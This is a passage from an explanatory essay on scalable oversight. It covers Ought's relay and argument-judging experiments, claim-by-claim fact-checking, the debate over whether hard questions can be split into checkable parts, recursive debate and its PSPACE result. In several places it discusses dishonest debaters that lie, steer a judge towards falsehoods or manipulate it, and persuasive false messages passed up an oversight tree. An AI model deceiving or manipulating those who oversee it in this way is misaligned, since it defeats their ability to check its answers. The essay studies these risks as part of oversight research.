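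The tree of summaries made errors easier to trace, since a reader who doubted a fact could follow it down to the original passage. Many current models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to write a summary, but a labeller still needs 12 hours to read the book.

### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018, Ought helped run an experiment to test whether people could solve programming problems in a relay. Each of 103 volunteers worked for ten minutes at a time, then handed the code and a shared page of notes to someone new. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs, and each would have taken a volunteer working alone between 20 and 90 minutes. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

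On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end of a chain of 41 people, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find it. One player recalled spending an entire turn reading the notes. Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step that needed no knowledge of the whole problem. The organisers thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they made no careful comparison, and the players had little chance to practise.

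Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Some judges saw a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

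| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With subclaims, 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true, but the method rejected more than half of all true claims. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results. In the last row, a step passed if almost all judges gave it more than 23 per cent. When Ought instead required about three-quarters of judges to give it at least 50 per cent, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment was too small to show whether adding subclaims was better than using quotations alone.

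Ought examined nine cases in which judges had accepted a false claim. In eight, the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. In one case, the conclusion was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences abroad. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite a ban. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, but no subclaim covered that. The critic could answer only with quotations, so they couldn't say that the conclusion didn't follow.

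These are early results from small experiments with inexperienced participants. *AGISF Week 4* describes some of the work that followed. Ought built Elicit, a search engine that divides a review of research papers into smaller tasks. This is a practical use of splitting, but it doesn't test whether people can judge answers beyond their own ability. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued for process supervision, training an AI system on the quality of its individual reasoning steps and not only on its results.

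### Checking an answer claim by claim

A more everyday version takes a long AI answer, splits it into single factual claims and checks each against a source. *FActScore* (2023) turned this into a widely used measure. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates:

score = number of facts the source supports / total number of facts

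An answer with 19 supported facts out of 20 scores 0.95, whether the unsupported one is a middle name or the dose of a drug. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains, the measure assumes that every fact is equally important, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports it, and that the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can improve it by saying less.

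Splitting a claim into parts can expose an error that a reader would otherwise miss. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes an automatic checker that may accept a three-part claim when the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same fault when its system left a complex claim in one piece.

The rule for combining the verdicts on the parts can bring the error back. *CREDENCE* describes its rule in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the whole claim gets the verdict that most of its parts receive, which would again let two true parts outvote a false one. In another, a single refuted part is enough to refute the claim, and only this stricter rule keeps the benefit of splitting.

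Accepting a claim only if every part passes also leads a checker to reject some true claims. Suppose a checker is right about 95 per cent of single parts and its errors are independent. With three parts per claim, it will accept 86 per cent of true claims and reject 95 per cent of claims with one false part. Splitting the same claims into six parts, without making the checker more accurate on each part, lowers the share of true claims it accepts to 74 per cent and raises the share of false claims it rejects to 96 per cent. If the smaller parts are easy enough to raise its accuracy to 99 per cent, it will accept 94 per cent of the true claims and reject 99 per cent of the false ones. A finer split therefore helps only if it makes each part easier to check, and splitting will look worse in a test with mostly true claims than in one with mostly false claims.

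This may partly explain why, as *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) points out, some studies found that splitting made fact-checking more accurate while others found the opposite. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four parts and accepted a claim only if the source supported every part. This made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four.

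Results on numerical claims conflict. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting claims improved a checker's macro-F1 by 31.6 per cent. (For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the checker is right when it gives that verdict with the share of claims deserving that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over all verdicts.) Some errors remained because the system had split a claim too finely or not enough. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting such claims made verdicts less accurate, mainly because some subquestions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the central fact. Subquestions also added little because the system already made several attempts at each claim, which covered different aspects of it.

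The evidence available for each part also matters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared checkers on several collections of claims. Splitting claims raised the F1 score by about 0.06 when each subclaim came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when the evidence for the whole claim was repeated for every subclaim. On another collection, adding subclaims without their own evidence lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07.

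The best level of detail depends on the claim and the checker, so *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a system to choose how finely to split each claim for the checker that will judge it. In most of this work the checker is a language model, so the results are only weak evidence of how much a human reader gains from a list of separate claims.

### When every claim is true

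Suppose someone asks an AI system which of two hospitals is safer for heart patients. It answers that each hospital treated 1,000 such patients last year, that 41 of them died at Hospital A, and that 24 died at Hospital B. A fact-checker confirms every number. The full records look like this:

| | Serious cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 of 800 died (5%) | 1 of 200 died (0.5%) | 41 of 1,000 died (4.1%) |
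| Hospital B | 16 of 200 died (8%) | 8 of 800 died (1%) | 24 of 1,000 died (2.4%) |

Hospital A had the lower death rate for both serious and mild cases. Its overall rate was higher only because it took in four times as many serious cases. The answer contains no false claim and would get a perfect FActScore, yet it points a patient to the hospital with the higher death rate for both kinds of case.

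The error is the unstated claim that the two hospitals treat similar patients. To catch it, someone has to check what the answer implies as well as what it states. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* presents more than 1,000 political claims, for which trained annotators wrote yes-or-no subquestions about both what each claim states and what it implies. Before writing the questions, the annotators could read a professional fact-checker's explanation of each claim, which an ordinary checker wouldn't have.

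Selective quotation works in a similar way. In Ought's experiment, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. It was supported by two accurate quotations from a review, "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". But the reviewer was describing immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The clues to their age were scattered through the review, so the experiment's critic couldn't fit them into a short quotation.

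A bad split can also produce true statements that answer a different question. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a system that had to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The small model that planned the search asked for his mother instead of his father. The search correctly returned Anne Livingstone. The model then asked for her parents and wrongly answered "Helenor Hay". Every search result was accurate, so a person who checked them one at a time would have approved them all. Anyone who compared the first subquestion with the original question could have spotted the mistake.

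### The cost of checking everything

Even if each part is easy to judge, there may be far too many parts to check. A tree with a width of 4 and a depth of 6 has 4^6, or 4,096, leaves. Above them are 1,365 places where a question splits, and at each one somebody has to check that the parts cover the question and that the combining rule is right. At fifteen minutes each, these 5,461 judgements would take one person about 34 weeks of full-time work. With four judges for every step, the minimum in Ought's study, the total would be more than two and a half person-years. One more level of splitting gives 16,384 leaves, and a depth of 10 gives more than a million.

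False objections would add up too. Even if the judges wrongly objected to only one sound step in a thousand, a flawless tree of this size would draw at least one objection about 99.6 per cent of the time.

Checking a random sample takes less work but can easily miss an isolated error. If one of the 4,096 leaves is false, a sample of 100 has a 2.4 per cent chance of including it. If 5 per cent of the leaves are false, the same sample will almost certainly include at least one. Sampling therefore works well for catching careless answers with errors throughout, but not for catching an answer whose author needs only one false leaf to reach the wrong conclusion.

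Ought planned to avoid running such trees in full by reusing answers to repeated subquestions and eventually training a model to imitate the people doing the work. Under amplification, a person who splits a question into four subquestions reads only four answers, however deep the full tree would be. But the person has to trust those answers, and their reliability depends on how well training went in all the earlier rounds. Debate also avoids the full tree, since the judge follows a single path of six splits.

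## Whether every hard question can be split into small checkable parts

Sampling, amplification and debate all save work by not going through the whole tree, but they require a suitable tree to exist. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people could answer any hard question through a large enough tree of small steps, each within one person's grasp. Nobody has proved or refuted this, partly because its supporters and critics often have different versions in mind.

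### A weak form and a strong form

Few people dispute the weak form of the hypothesis, that many useful questions split well. Even John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher and sharp critic of the hypothesis, points out that assembly lines and competitive markets already divide production into parts that work well separately.

The strong form of the claim is that every question can be split into small steps with a manageable amount of work. Supervising very capable AI systems in general would require something close to this, because one part that nobody can split may make every answer above it unreliable. The tree with a width of 4 and a depth of 6 had 1,365 places where a question splits. If each of those questions independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of splitting well, all of them would split well only about 26 per cent of the time. People can sometimes recover from a bad split by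 trying another, so the true odds may be better.

A tree of subquestions can exist but be far too large to work through, like the tree of all possible chess games. For other questions, there may be a small tree that nobody could find without already understanding the answer. Most of the dispute is about whether people working in short, separate turns could find the right ways to split a question.

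### The case for the hypothesis

In his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller of Ought argued that a tree of people passing messages can carry out any algorithm, since they could run a programming language one instruction at a time. If the tree fails on a problem that a computer could solve, it must be because the people in it couldn't put together the right program from short tasks. This shows that a tree exists for any question a computer could answer, but it doesn't show that people can find it.

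Stuhlmüller was prepared to accept very large trees of subquestions, because Ought never planned to run them in full. A person could therefore break a probability question into a list of every possible outcome, which is correct but extremely slow. He acknowledged that this resembled the AI of earlier decades, when programmers tried to write out the rules of thought by hand. He thought the main advantage over those attempts was the willingness to use methods that require exponential amounts of computation.

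People could also use the tree of subquestions to decide how to split a question. The first subquestion would be "What approach should we take to this problem?" and the second would ask for the result of following that approach. With a larger budget, the people answering the first subquestion might come up with a completely different plan. They could also ask how best to look for a plan.

Amplification requires less of any one person, who only has to split questions slightly too hard for the current assistant. But in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invites arguments against his approach and lists obstacles that could make it fail, including the possibility that amplification can't handle some important parts of cognition.

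Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, gives a different supporting argument, which is that people already think by working through subproblems. For example, someone choosing a present for a friend might consider what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. If all long thinking works like this, splitting a question among many people only divides up work that one person would do in the same way.

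### One long train of thought or many short ones

Harth nevertheless concludes that a tree of people would not become superintelligent. A person thinking alone keeps switching between asking questions and answering them, and each answer suggests a better question. A person in the tree who has an hour can switch only a limited number of times.

He illustrates this with a simple model in which each answer increases the person's understanding by a fixed fraction, c, of what they already understand. After t subquestions, understanding has grown by a factor of:

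(1 + c)^t

Suppose solving a problem requires a person's understanding to grow a thousandfold, and each answer from the tree increases it by 10 per cent. The person then needs answers to 73 subquestions. If they have only an hour, and that is enough time for just 30, their understanding grows about 17-fold and they fail, even if every answer is perfect. Now suppose someone working alone spends just five seconds on each question, and so gains only a thousandth as much from it, or 0.01 per cent. They solve the problem after about 69,000 questions, which take 96 hours.

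The model depends on its assumption about growth. If each answer instead took the person a fixed share of the way to the solution, a few dozen subquestions would be enough for any problem. Harth rejects the idea of a fixed share because one good hint may nearly finish a textbook exercise on complex numbers, while one answer about prime numbers makes little progress on a famous problem in number theory.

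One possible reply is Stuhlmüller's suggestion to ask the tree how to split the problem. Harth doubts that this would work, because good subquestions usually come from the answers to earlier ones. He thinks finding the best ones in advance should therefore be about as hard as solving the problem. When he gets stuck, he is usually looking for another angle on the problem, not the answer to a subquestion he already has.

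Writing everything down also loses information. The person who asks a subquestion gets the answer but not the understanding the helper built up while finding it. They may also miss a discovery that matters more to the main question than the answer they asked for. As far as Harth remembers, one of the main concepts in his own essays began as a footnote. Letting people go back to the same helper, or refer others to them, would reduce this loss. But Harth gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would never get people with no background in a subject, working in turns of at most thirty minutes, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook.

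Much of this objection is about finding an answer. Someone who has already found the answer can also show how to split the question. For example, Harth breaks a short proof about linear transformations of a seven-dimensional space into seven claims. One is the identity x² + x + 1 = (x + ½)² + ¾, which anyone who remembers school algebra can check. Only two require explaining concepts specific to the field. This is why Harth is more hopeful about debate, where the debaters choose how to split the question.

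### What human organisations suggest

Wentworth's main argument, published in 2022, is based on experience. He says that a tree of people who each have a little time and can delegate to others is a bureaucracy, and bureaucracies are rarely known for solving hard problems. Most people in them are trying to help, so better intentions alone wouldn't fix the problem. He also cites the poor results of Ought's relay experiment.

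An engineer who joined the discussion explained why design work is hard to split. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until they all understand much of the whole task. The best fix for a laser problem may be to change the software, and the best fix for a chip problem may be to discover that the customer never needed the feature. The engineer expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred, each working a tenth of the time.

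Wei Dai, another participant, replied that according to economic theory, much of the waste in organisations comes from people having different interests. Copies of one person who all want the same thing wouldn't fight over credit or budgets. Wentworth answered that startups of about twenty people, with little internal politics, still have plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks much of the difficulty is in finding out what matters to whom and who got what wrong.

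The experience of one shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic gives some support to Wentworth's side. The housemates spent hours a week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then switched to charging one dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and most of the negotiating stopped. They had trusted each other all along, so they saved time because they had an easier way to communicate costs.

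Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that a human organisation has to train every member in a good procedure, while an organisation made of copies of one AI model needs to develop the procedure only once and so can use a far more elaborate one. Wentworth partly accepted this, and said that if this is what makes the difference, testing such procedures on people should be a priority. Shah had also predicted before the relay began that ten minutes would be too short, and would have been more optimistic about thirty. The relay is therefore weak evidence against trees with longer turns.

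Wentworth also worries about a problem that can arise without bad intentions. Somebody near the bottom of the tree might ignore their question and write instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a persuasive argument attached. If one person in a thousand did this, a tree with a million leaves would contain a thousand such messages. People would pass the most persuasive ones furthest up the tree, whether or not they were true. Wentworth says he would be a lot more optimistic about a tree whose members could run frequent experiments. These would help weed out false messages, but only on subquestions that an experiment can settle.

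Experience with organisations is probably better evidence about finding answers than about checking them. But the engineer's point applies to checking too, because a reviewer who sees only the laser can't tell that the software was the real problem.

### Whether the whole can be both capable and safe

Yudkowsky challenged Christiano's proposal in 2018. He doubted that small pieces of thought would add up to a system that was both highly capable and safe, and he complained that the proposal left too many details open. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's reply seemed to resolve it but make another worse. Yudkowsky could not see any single set of choices that would make the whole scheme work.

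Choosing how long each person works involves a trade-off. Someone with a week can learn a subject and have new ideas, but much of their reasoning will stay in their head, where nobody can inspect it. If they have only ten minutes, they leave a nearly complete record but may not understand the problem. Message length involves a similar trade-off. Stuhlmüller noted that short messages are easier to automate and give fewer openings for a certain class of attack, but he expected people to need somewhat longer ones than those in his examples.

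Even if a tree of subquestions can run any algorithm, this doesn't show that every hard question can be split into small parts that people can meaningfully check. Suppose each person carries out one instruction of a program too complicated for any of them to understand. The tree might give excellent answers, and each person could truthfully say that their own step was correct, but nobody would have judged what the program as a whole was doing. Their approval of each step is meaningful only if they understand why the step helps.

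Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about who has to prove what. Yudkowsky wants to see one concrete design that would work. Christiano, who doesn't claim to have solved the problem, wants an argument that rules out every version of the approach, since a flaw in one version may only be a reason to try another. Neither has got what he asked for, so their exchange doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

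Yudkowsky discussed the wider subject with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving had worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong that November, covers the 90-minute conversation. They began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, while the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed Resolution's plans and then scalable oversight at length.

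The strong form of the hypothesis is hard to test. If people successfully split questions that experts can already answer, that would support the weak form but provide little evidence about questions no expert can answer. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, experiments on today's best models can only study systems less capable than superintelligence. Resolution therefore plans to add mathematical models and scaled-down experiments designed to reproduce problems that arise above human level.

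### Knowledge that nobody can write out as steps

Experts often know things they can't fully explain. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, because the judgement draws on thousands of earlier patients. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is a problem for the strong form of the hypothesis, since people answering subquestions can pass on only what they can write down.

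Stuhlmüller gave the example of a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has solved many easier problems and developed an intuition for the subject. People with fifteen minutes each would have to replace that intuition with written notes detailed enough for a stranger to use. He suggested starting by writing down precisely what every term and statement in the problem means, but said he wasn't sure how to do it.

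Language raises the same difficulty. A fluent speaker can tell at once whether one sentence contradicts another, but people who don't know the language would have to work out what each sentence means from the meanings of smaller phrases. Stuhlmüller said that finding the right way to split this task is substantially harder than the task itself.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main advantage AI systems have over people may be learned knowledge, whereas most theory about debate assumes it is computing power. The extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held principle, says that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computing device. Even a very capable AI is therefore unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems that no efficient program can solve. When AlphaFold, a program that predicts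 the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, Lechner and colleagues suggest that it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

If they are right, splitting an answer may help less than the theory of debate suggests. A long calculation can be split into short ones that a person can check, but a pattern learned from millions of proteins may leave the judge with a final claim such as "chains like this one usually fold this way", which no further reasoning would settle. The argument still doesn't rule out an advantage in computation. "Efficiently" allows for a large slowdown, and a calculation that takes a computer an hour could take a person many lifetimes.

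There are other ways to check learned knowledge. A laboratory can measure a protein's shape, and a hospital can test a diagnostic system on patients whose illnesses are already known. These tests show how reliable the system is on similar cases. For an unusual case, the judge must decide whether the track record still applies, which may require expertise.

Lechner and colleagues also study how debaters learn what counts as a right answer. In their model, a proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions and a responder argues against each answer. The debaters don't know the judge's exact standard in advance. After each exchange, they see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. For some problems, debaters who each try to win never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Presumably a responder who argues only to win may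 never try the arguments that would reveal how the judge decides.

A judge's errors can do much more damage in debate than wrong answers do in ordinary learning. For some problems, debaters who would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge make on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. Ignoring constant factors, if d = 20 and k = 100, the debaters make about 2,000 mistakes, while an ordinary learner that sees the answers, some of them wrong, makes about 165 on a problem of similar difficulty. These are worst cases constructed for a proof, and real questions may lead to fewer mistakes, but a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time doesn't guarantee that the system will be right that often.

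### Signs that a question is splitting badly

Even if the strong form is false, a person with a particular question only needs to know whether that question splits. Suppose a town runs 40 diesel buses, each covering 250 kilometres a day, and wants a plan for replacing them with electric buses that can go 200 kilometres on a full charge. The council gives three people a subquestion each:

- How many electric buses does the town need?
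- Where should they charge?
- What timetable should they follow?

The first person assumes that buses can top up at fast chargers along the route, and answers 40. The second assumes that the town will buy enough buses to rotate them, and recommends charging overnight at the depot. The third sees no reason to change the timetable, which has no long breaks. Each answer is reasonable on its own assumptions, but if the town followed all three, every bus would run out of power with 50 kilometres left to drive that day.

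These answers depend on one another, which is a problem. A quick test is to change one answer and see whether the others would have to change too. In a good split, most would stay the same, but here, if the town decided on fast chargers after all, the timetable would need charging breaks.

Another warning sign can appear when the answers are combined. Whoever puts the plan together can't find the fault from "40 buses", "at the depot" and "no change" alone. They also need to know the range of a bus, the length of the routes and the assumptions behind each answer, which is nearly everything the three people knew. If they have to redo the work to see whether the answers fit together, splitting the question has saved very little work.

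The council might try to fix this by first asking, "Which combination of buses, chargers and timetable would suit the town best?", but that just restates the original question. A subquestion is too hard if answering it requires the ability to answer the whole question. Splitting it again may just produce another version of the same question.

A better split starts with the choice the other answers depend on. One person works out a plan with depot charging only, which needs at least 50 buses because the fleet covers 10,000 kilometres a day and each bus can cover 200. Another works out a plan with fast chargers on the routes, which keeps the fleet at 40 but adds the cost of the chargers and longer breaks. Each subquestion includes its own charging assumption, so the council can compare the two plans on cost and service without having to rework either. Splitting the question this way requires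 someone who already understands how range, charging and timetables affect each other.

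## Debate, in which an opponent chooses which part to check

In debate, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. Their exchange determines which small part of the answer the judge examines, so the judge doesn't need to know how to split it. The two systems can be copies of one model that trains by arguing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

### The basic game

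In the simplest version, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Once the systems are trained, users can ask for an answer without running a debate.

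Suppose the question is again where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, might answer "Alaska" and the other, Bob, "Bali". The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost for giving up on Alaska. The debate stays short because nobody lists every advantage of every destination.

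Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this is true for a given kind of question and judge.

### From a whole tree to one path

Recursive debate applies the game to a decomposition tree:

1. The defender splits its claim into subclaims that together support it.
2. The opponent picks a subclaim that it thinks is false.
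3. The defender splits that subclaim, the opponent picks again, and so on.
4. When the judge can decide the remaining claim directly, the judge rules on it. Whoever wins this ruling wins the whole debate.

In a tree of width 4 and depth 6, the defender makes six splits and states 24 subclaims, and the judge rules on one leaf out of 4,096. If exactly one leaf is false, a path chosen at random has a 0.02 per cent chance of reaching it, while an opponent that knows where it is will reach it every time. Debate therefore beats random sampling only because the opponent knows something about where the errors are.

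*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large set of changes to a program, and another reviews them.

| Round | The coding system | The reviewing system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submits the changes as correct | Claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input |
| 2 | Traces the function step by step for that input and gets the right value | Challenges one step, which calls a library function (ready-made code that the program uses) |
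| 3 | Cites the library's documentation | Claims that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation |

The judge only has to look up which version the live system runs. Nobody has to read the rest of the code or write out the whole tree of possible objections.

If the versions differ, the coding system loses, even though its function might still return the right value if the library function works the same way in both. The ruling shows that the coding system's argument was bad, but not necessarily that its code was. The system could have avoided the loss by testing the function with the version on the live system. Over many debates, losses like this should teach it to use arguments that survive a challenge, and no such argument exists if the code is wrong.

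### Why one leaf can decide the whole debate

Harth's essays on factored cognition include a formal model of debate. In this model, an explanation of a claim s is a list of statements, s₁ to sₙ, plus the extra statement that s₁ to sₙ together imply s. In the bus-lane report, an opponent who suspected that traffic fell across the whole town would choose to check this extra statement.

The list includes the statement that the others imply the claim, so if the claim is false, at least one statement on the list must be false, and the opponent can pick it. When the defender explains that statement, the new list must also contain a false one, so the opponent can keep the debate on false statements until the end. If the original claim is true and the defender uses only true statements, the opponent has no false statement to pick.

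The defender also needs the last statement to be easy enough for the judge. Let d(s) be the difficulty of verifying a statement, on a scale where the judge can manage anything up to 1. The defender's plan for explaining every statement the opponent might pick forms a tree, T, and the opponent chooses a path, p, through it. The judge sees only the end of the path, so the difficulty of a path, d(p), is the difficulty of its last statement. A defender with a true claim can win if:

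min over T of (max over p in T of d(p)) ≤ 1

In words, there must be a way to explain the claim so that no leaf is too hard for the judge. Harth proves that this is possible for exactly the claims that fall in one of a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the statements that the judge can verify directly. The next adds every statement that can be explained using only statements from the bottom layer, and so on.

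The proof goes one layer at a time. If every statement in a claim's explanation has a suitable tree, joining those trees under the claim gives a suitable tree for the claim. Conversely, if the claim has a suitable tree, removing the claim from the top leaves a suitable tree for each statement in its explanation.

The result depends on both debaters being as strong as possible. A weaker defender may miss the easy explanation and lose while defending a true claim, and a weaker opponent may not pick the statement that the defender would have struggled to support.

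In Harth's model, the defender wins only if the judge can confidently verify the last statement, so the defender loses if the judge is only 80 per cent sure. Few claims about traffic would pass this test. To win, a lying defender must end on a false statement that looks simple and obviously true. Harth thinks this would be extremely hard within the rules, but he worries that a very capable defender might manipulate the judge instead. The opponent in his model can only point at statements, so it couldn't warn the judge. Letting both sides speak freely would solve that problem but weaken the argument that honesty wins.

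### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out how much a limited judge could learn from debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory (at most a fixed power of the problem's length) and no limit on time. The computer can reuse its memory, so it may take exponentially many steps. PSPACE contains both P and NP, as well as problems such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

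They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that a debate with perfect play gives the right answer in a polynomial number of statements.

The proof replaces the judge with a fast program, H. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. H reads the question and their statements, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. In the table, ∃x means "there is some x" and ∀y means "for every y".

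| Statements in the debate | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

With two statements, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that holds up against every reply y. The symbols alternate because Alice needs only one good statement at each of her turns, but it has to work whatever Bob says next. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula like the one in the last row, with polynomially many alternating turns, so under perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

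The basic game can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can find the winner by trying the possible debates one after another and reusing the same memory, so it needs only about as much memory as one transcript. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying idea to 1981 research on "alternating" Turing machines, theoretical computers that work like a game between two players.

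*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, illustrates the method with a small example about counting primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. It says that 5 of them are between 1 and 10 and 4 are between 11 and 20. The opponent knows that there are only 4 primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), so it picks the lower half. The debater then claims that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10. The opponent picks the range from 6 to 10, where a judge checks the five numbers and finds only one prime, 7.

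Halving the range of numbers up to about a billion 30 times leaves a single number. The judge checks whether each pair of counts adds up and whether the last number is prime. The debaters have the much harder job of knowing how many primes each range contains.

The same halving works for a long calculation. Alice gives the final result and the state of the calculation halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. Narrowing a million steps down to one takes about 20 rounds, provided the state at any moment is short enough to write down in full.

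A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), measures how little of a debate the judge needs to read. The debaters are given a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

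They also prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. But this number is a poor guide to how much work a person would have to do, because the judge in the proof already knows how the circuit is wired. A person who sees one line of an unfamiliar program may need a lot of background to understand it.

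### What the result assumes

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest side can always find the flaw. In the prime-counting example, the opponent has to know which half contains the wrong count. If it knows only that the total is wrong, it can only guess. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, and much of the later theory is an attempt to do without it.

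The theorem also models the judge as a program that never makes a mistake. People tend to accept weak arguments for things they already believe, so a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards a falsehood that the judge is inclined to believe. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or finding out which people judge well and giving their votes more weight.

Some leaves may also contain words that the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Because she said "first", she can't switch to an earlier step if the lemma turns out to be sound. The debate might end with a short inference about "free functors", a concept from advanced mathematics. A judge who has never heard of them could still see that the conclusion follows from premises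 both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only appears logical.

For debate to work, the debaters must not be able to lie about the evidence. If they argue about how a coin landed and nobody shows the judge the coin, the debate can't settle the question.

The halving method also fails when a process involves chance. Suppose a debater claims that a simulated fair coin came up heads 100 times in a row. Each flip is plausible, so the opponent has no bad step to pick, even though the chance of the whole sequence is less than one in a million trillion trillion. Fixing the random numbers in advance would remove the problem in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to debate that way.

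The rule that one false subclaim loses the debate works best when the conclusion needs every subclaim. Li and colleagues describe a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose a defender says that 66 of 99 papers do, and the opponent shows that one of the 66 doesn't. The defender loses, although 65 papers would still be a clear majority. An honest defender can avoid this by describing each paper correctly, but that may be hard when the evidence conflicts. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the defender has overstated it. Later rules instead limit how far a conclusion may depend on small errors.

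The theorem assumes perfect play, which training may not produce. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a version that starts lying again. They present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### The same tree under amplification

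Amplification and debate both use a tree of smaller questions or claims, but in different ways. The table compares them on the tree of width 4 and depth 6.

| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits? | A person, or a model that imitates how people split questions | The defending AI system |
| Who selects? | Nobody, because the assistant answers all four subquestions | The opposing AI system |
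| How much do they visit at a time? | One question and its four subquestions, at any level | Six splits from top to bottom, ending at one leaf |
| What does the person do? | Combines four answers into one | Rules on one leaf |
| What does the AI system learn from? | The combined answer to each question | Who won the whole debate |

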